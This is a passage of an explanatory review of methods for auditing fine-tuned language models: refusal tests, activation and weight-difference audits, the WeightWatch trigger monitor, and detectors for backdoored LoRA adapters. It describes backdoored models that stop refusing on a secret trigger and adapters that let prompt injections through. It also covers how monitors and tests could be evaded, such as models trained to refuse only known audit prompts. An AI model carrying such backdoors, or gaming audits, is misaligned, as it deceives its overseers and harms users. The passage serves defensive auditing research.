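Real models are less clear-cut, but 20 prompts still separated them well in Messenger's test of 14 models. Six of the seven chat models complied at most 57% of the time, and the other eight models complied at least 75% of the time. A threshold between these values puts every model in the expected group except Mistral, a chat model that really does comply with almost everything. AMS classified 10 of the 14 correctly, although it had to sort them into three categories instead of two. The prompts also flagged DarkIdol,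 which passes both tiers of AMS.

A behavioural test works for any kind of edit, including stitching. It doesn't strictly need a reference, but having one helps. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 57% looks bad alone, but less so next to the 93% its abliterated version gets on the same prompts. Messenger also concludes that auditors should combine AMS scores with behavioural tests.

### Speed, coverage and known test prompts

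Messenger's first argument for scanning activations is speed. On a data-centre GPU, a scan takes 10 to 40 seconds and the 20 prompts take 2 to 3 minutes. A hub with 3,000 uploads a day would need roughly one GPU running around the clock for the scans, or five for the prompts. That is a modest saving for a large hub and hardly noticeable for a company checking a single download. The behavioural test could also be faster with shorter replies. Messenger let the models write up to 256 tokens per reply but looked for refusals only in the first 250 characters, which is usually well under 100 tokens.

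A better argument for weight audits is that behavioural tests can miss topics. The 20 prompts covered nine categories of harm, or about two prompts each, so a model that had stopped refusing on just one topic could easily pass. But activation audits also use a fixed set of prompts and can have the same gap. The weight difference doesn't depend on prompts, but a number like E1 doesn't show which topic to test.

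An auditor who has the original model can look for such hints in the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses 10,000 random web texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, to compare models before and after it. For each of the first five tokens, the method averages the middle-layer activation differences across the texts and translates the result into words. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Adding the same difference to the model's activations while it wrote made its text resemble the fine-tuning data.

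In the study, an AI agent received this information, chatted with both models, and then had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. Across 33 models, the agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only chat, and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details. This could help an auditor narrow down which topics to test.

However, none of the 33 models had been fine-tuned specifically to remove refusal, and all had been trained for a narrow purpose. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, so a model fine-tuned more broadly might not show them.

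Messenger doesn't test the claim that a model trained to refuse known prompts could fool a behavioural test. The claim is plausible, but an auditor can write new prompts and keep them private. AMS may have the same weakness, since its prompts are presumably easy to find.

It is also hard to show that an audit catches models that behavioural tests miss. If researchers label the models by their replies, an audit that correctly disagrees with those replies counts as wrong. Researchers instead need models in which they have planted a known hidden behaviour, and studies of backdoors provide such models.

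### Models that stop refusing only on a trigger

A backdoored model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger, such as a made-up word. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could send thousands of harmful prompts and get only refusals, so testing behaviour alone can miss the backdoor.

Zhong and Raghunathan developed a monitor for this case, WeightWatch, in *Watch the Weights*. It uses the weight difference to decide what to watch for while the model is running:

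1. Calculate ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and take the 20 strongest output directions of each. This gives 40 directions per layer.
2. Run the candidate on ordinary conversations. For every token, calculate the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values.
3. Flag a new prompt or reply if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

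If tokens' similarity to one direction stayed between −0.10 and 0.25 in ordinary conversations, a token that reached 0.60 would set off the alarm. The auditor doesn't have to know what the direction means or what the trigger is.

The false positive rate depends on how many conversations the auditor has recorded. Suppose there are n − 1 of them. If the next conversation is just as ordinary, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions,

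$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}$$

approximately. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, the limit is 4%. This assumes that later conversations resemble the recorded ones, so users who write in a new language could cause many more false alarms.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine set-ups that differed in their triggers and in how the backdoor got into the model, all using versions of Llama 2 7B, which is now quite old. They report that WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of completions with a trigger, with false positive rates of 0.2% to 0.7% on ordinary conversations.

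That range fits only eight of the nine set-ups. In the ninth, WeightWatch flagged 67% of completions but only 27% of prompts before the model began to answer. The researchers suspect this is because two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", often occur in ordinary conversations, so the recorded range already included their effect. In a new model with rarer triggers, the rate rose to 53% for prompts but only to 70% for completions. Common triggers therefore don't seem to fully explain the result, although the comparison is less reliable because the new model also wrote somewhat incoherently.

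The reported rates for WeightWatch apply to a trigger's first appearance. After an alarm, the standard version widens its range to include the new value, so the same trigger might not raise another alarm. An operator would probably want to leave flagged prompts out of the range.

WeightWatch caught far more triggered prompts than BEAT, a behavioural method that adds the suspicious text to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing. On five backdoored models, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 2%, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% on each model at a false positive rate below 2%. Zhong and Raghunathan used more varied ordinary conversations than BEAT's developers had, including jailbreak attempts that are hard to tell from triggers.

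It would also be useful to compare WeightWatch with a filter that reads the model's answers. Llama-Guard, for example, could flag a harmful answer whatever trigger produced it. WeightWatch can often raise an alarm before the model writes anything, and it might detect hidden behaviour that doesn't look harmful in the text, such as a subtle error in a program. But if the model has only stopped refusing harmful requests, a provider could try the filter first.

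### Unlearned models and missing originals

WeightWatch was less consistent on unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget a topic. The task was to flag questions about the forgotten material:

| What the training was meant to remove | Completions flagged |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of Harry Potter | 91% |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge | 36% |
| Harmful content in general | 95% |

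False positive rates stayed below 2%. The second model suggests that not every safety-related change leaves a clear signal in the strongest directions of ΔW.

WeightWatch also needs the original model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried taking the directions from the candidate's weights alone, for the same five models as in the comparison with BEAT. At a false positive rate of about 10%, the monitor flagged 100% of completions for two models, 45% and 43% for two others, and 7% for the last, which is worse than flagging 10% of completions at random.

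They acknowledge that WeightWatch isn't robust against someone who knows how it works.

### Monitoring a model doesn't certify it

WeightWatch can flag a trigger when a user sends it, but a platform has to decide about an uploaded model before anyone uses it. The platform could run the model on a large sample of conversations and read the ones with the most extreme values. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million conversations for three popular chat models, and used GPT-5.1 to summarize what the extreme conversations had in common.

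The method found far more directions related to emojis in Qwen 2.5 than in the other two models, and this matched a real difference in behaviour. When the researchers gave all three models 50 prompts where emojis would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But the method missed other things, such as politics, which made up 2% to 4% of the samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data but wasn't mentioned in any of the summaries for OLMo.

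To reveal a backdoor, the sample has to contain the trigger. Otherwise the extreme conversations will all be harmless, and a platform could wrongly clear the model on that basis. The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues rules out a test that works for every possible backdoor, but a test could still detect the common kinds.

### Backdoored adapters

Several researchers have looked for such a test for LoRA adapters. A LoRA fine-tune often comes as a small separate file, the adapter, which the user adds to the original model. The adapter contains the weight difference, so an auditor doesn't have to compute it by subtraction.

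*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for each of three models with two to three billion weights. Each detector calculates five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in a single layer, including the size of the adapter's change and how concentrated that change is in its strongest direction. A classifier trained on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters then combines the 20 numbers. Each detector classified 50 new harmless adapters and 50 new backdoored ones without a mistake.

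This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new adapters closely resembled the old ones. They had the same two kinds of trigger, and the harmless adapters came from four of the eight datasets the classifier had already learned from. With no false alarms among 50 harmless adapters, the true false-alarm rate for one model could still be as high as about 6%. The researchers also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

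A second study shows how badly such results can transfer. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) examines adapters that turn a model into a filter against prompt injection. Backdoored adapters let an attack through if it starts with the trigger. The auditor's problem is the same, although these models don't refuse anything.

In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, Lelle found that the size of the change varied more from matrix to matrix in backdoored adapters than in clean ones. This variation perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from 4 clean ones. The same measure had an AUROC of only 0.65 on the seven-billion-weight version and 0.56 on a small Llama model. On that Llama model, the average size of the change separated the two groups perfectly, but there were only six adapters.

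Even the perfect result is fragile, because the gap between the highest clean value and the lowest backdoored one was only about a third of the spread among the four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter could easily have scored as high as a backdoored one.

The two studies also reached different conclusions about what to measure. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found measures of concentration among the more useful ones, but Lelle found them close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.64. This may be because the first study examined only the attention matrices, while Lelle's backdoors changed the feed-forward matrices more. The tasks were also very different. Nobody seems to have run both detectors on the same adapters.

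Lelle compared the weight measure with a behavioural test, which puts phrases in front of malicious prompts and checks whether any of them makes the model let through prompts it would otherwise block. The phrases don't have to include the exact trigger, because similar ones can also work. A model trained with a reference to one internet standard as its trigger also let through 96% of attacks that cited other standards in the same series, but only 17% of those that cited standards from other organizations.

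When some of the test phrases were close to the trigger, the behavioural test perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters for the small Qwen model. When none were close, it still caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters without a false alarm, and the weight measure caught the rest. The same behavioural threshold also worked on the larger Qwen model, flagging all six backdoored adapters tested and passing the one clean adapter. However, one of the behavioural test's two measures failed completely with another trigger made of ordinary words.

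An auditor therefore has to calibrate a weight measure for each original model before relying on it. The behavioural test transferred better in this study, but it depends on the auditor guessing roughly what the trigger looks like.

### Which test answers which question

| Auditor | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Has the upload lost its refusal? | Private harmful prompts, also given to the original |
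| Platform | Which uploads need more testing? | Weight and activation audits |
| Company | Are these the publisher's files? | Signature and hash |
| Company | Does the model refuse what matters to us? | Prompts in the company's own languages and subject areas |
| Provider | Did this fine-tune weaken refusal? | The same prompts before and after training |
| Provider | Is someone using a hidden trigger? | WeightWatch, perhaps with a filter on the answers |

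A platform that only hosts files can't monitor how people use them. It could still run a short behavioural test on every upload, then run longer tests only on models with a suspicious weight difference, even if they refused every prompt in the short test.

A company that runs the model itself can use WeightWatch if it has the original model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran all their experiments at 16-bit precision, so a company with a 4-bit copy would have to check whether rounding errors obscure the useful directions.

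A provider can calibrate its tests more easily because it has plenty of ordinary traffic and its earlier fine-tunes show what harmless changes to the original look like. It would still have to make some backdoored examples to train a detector like the one by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a service with 100,000 conversations a day would get about 500 false alarms daily. Filtering the flagged answers before the user sees them would be more practical than having a person read them all.
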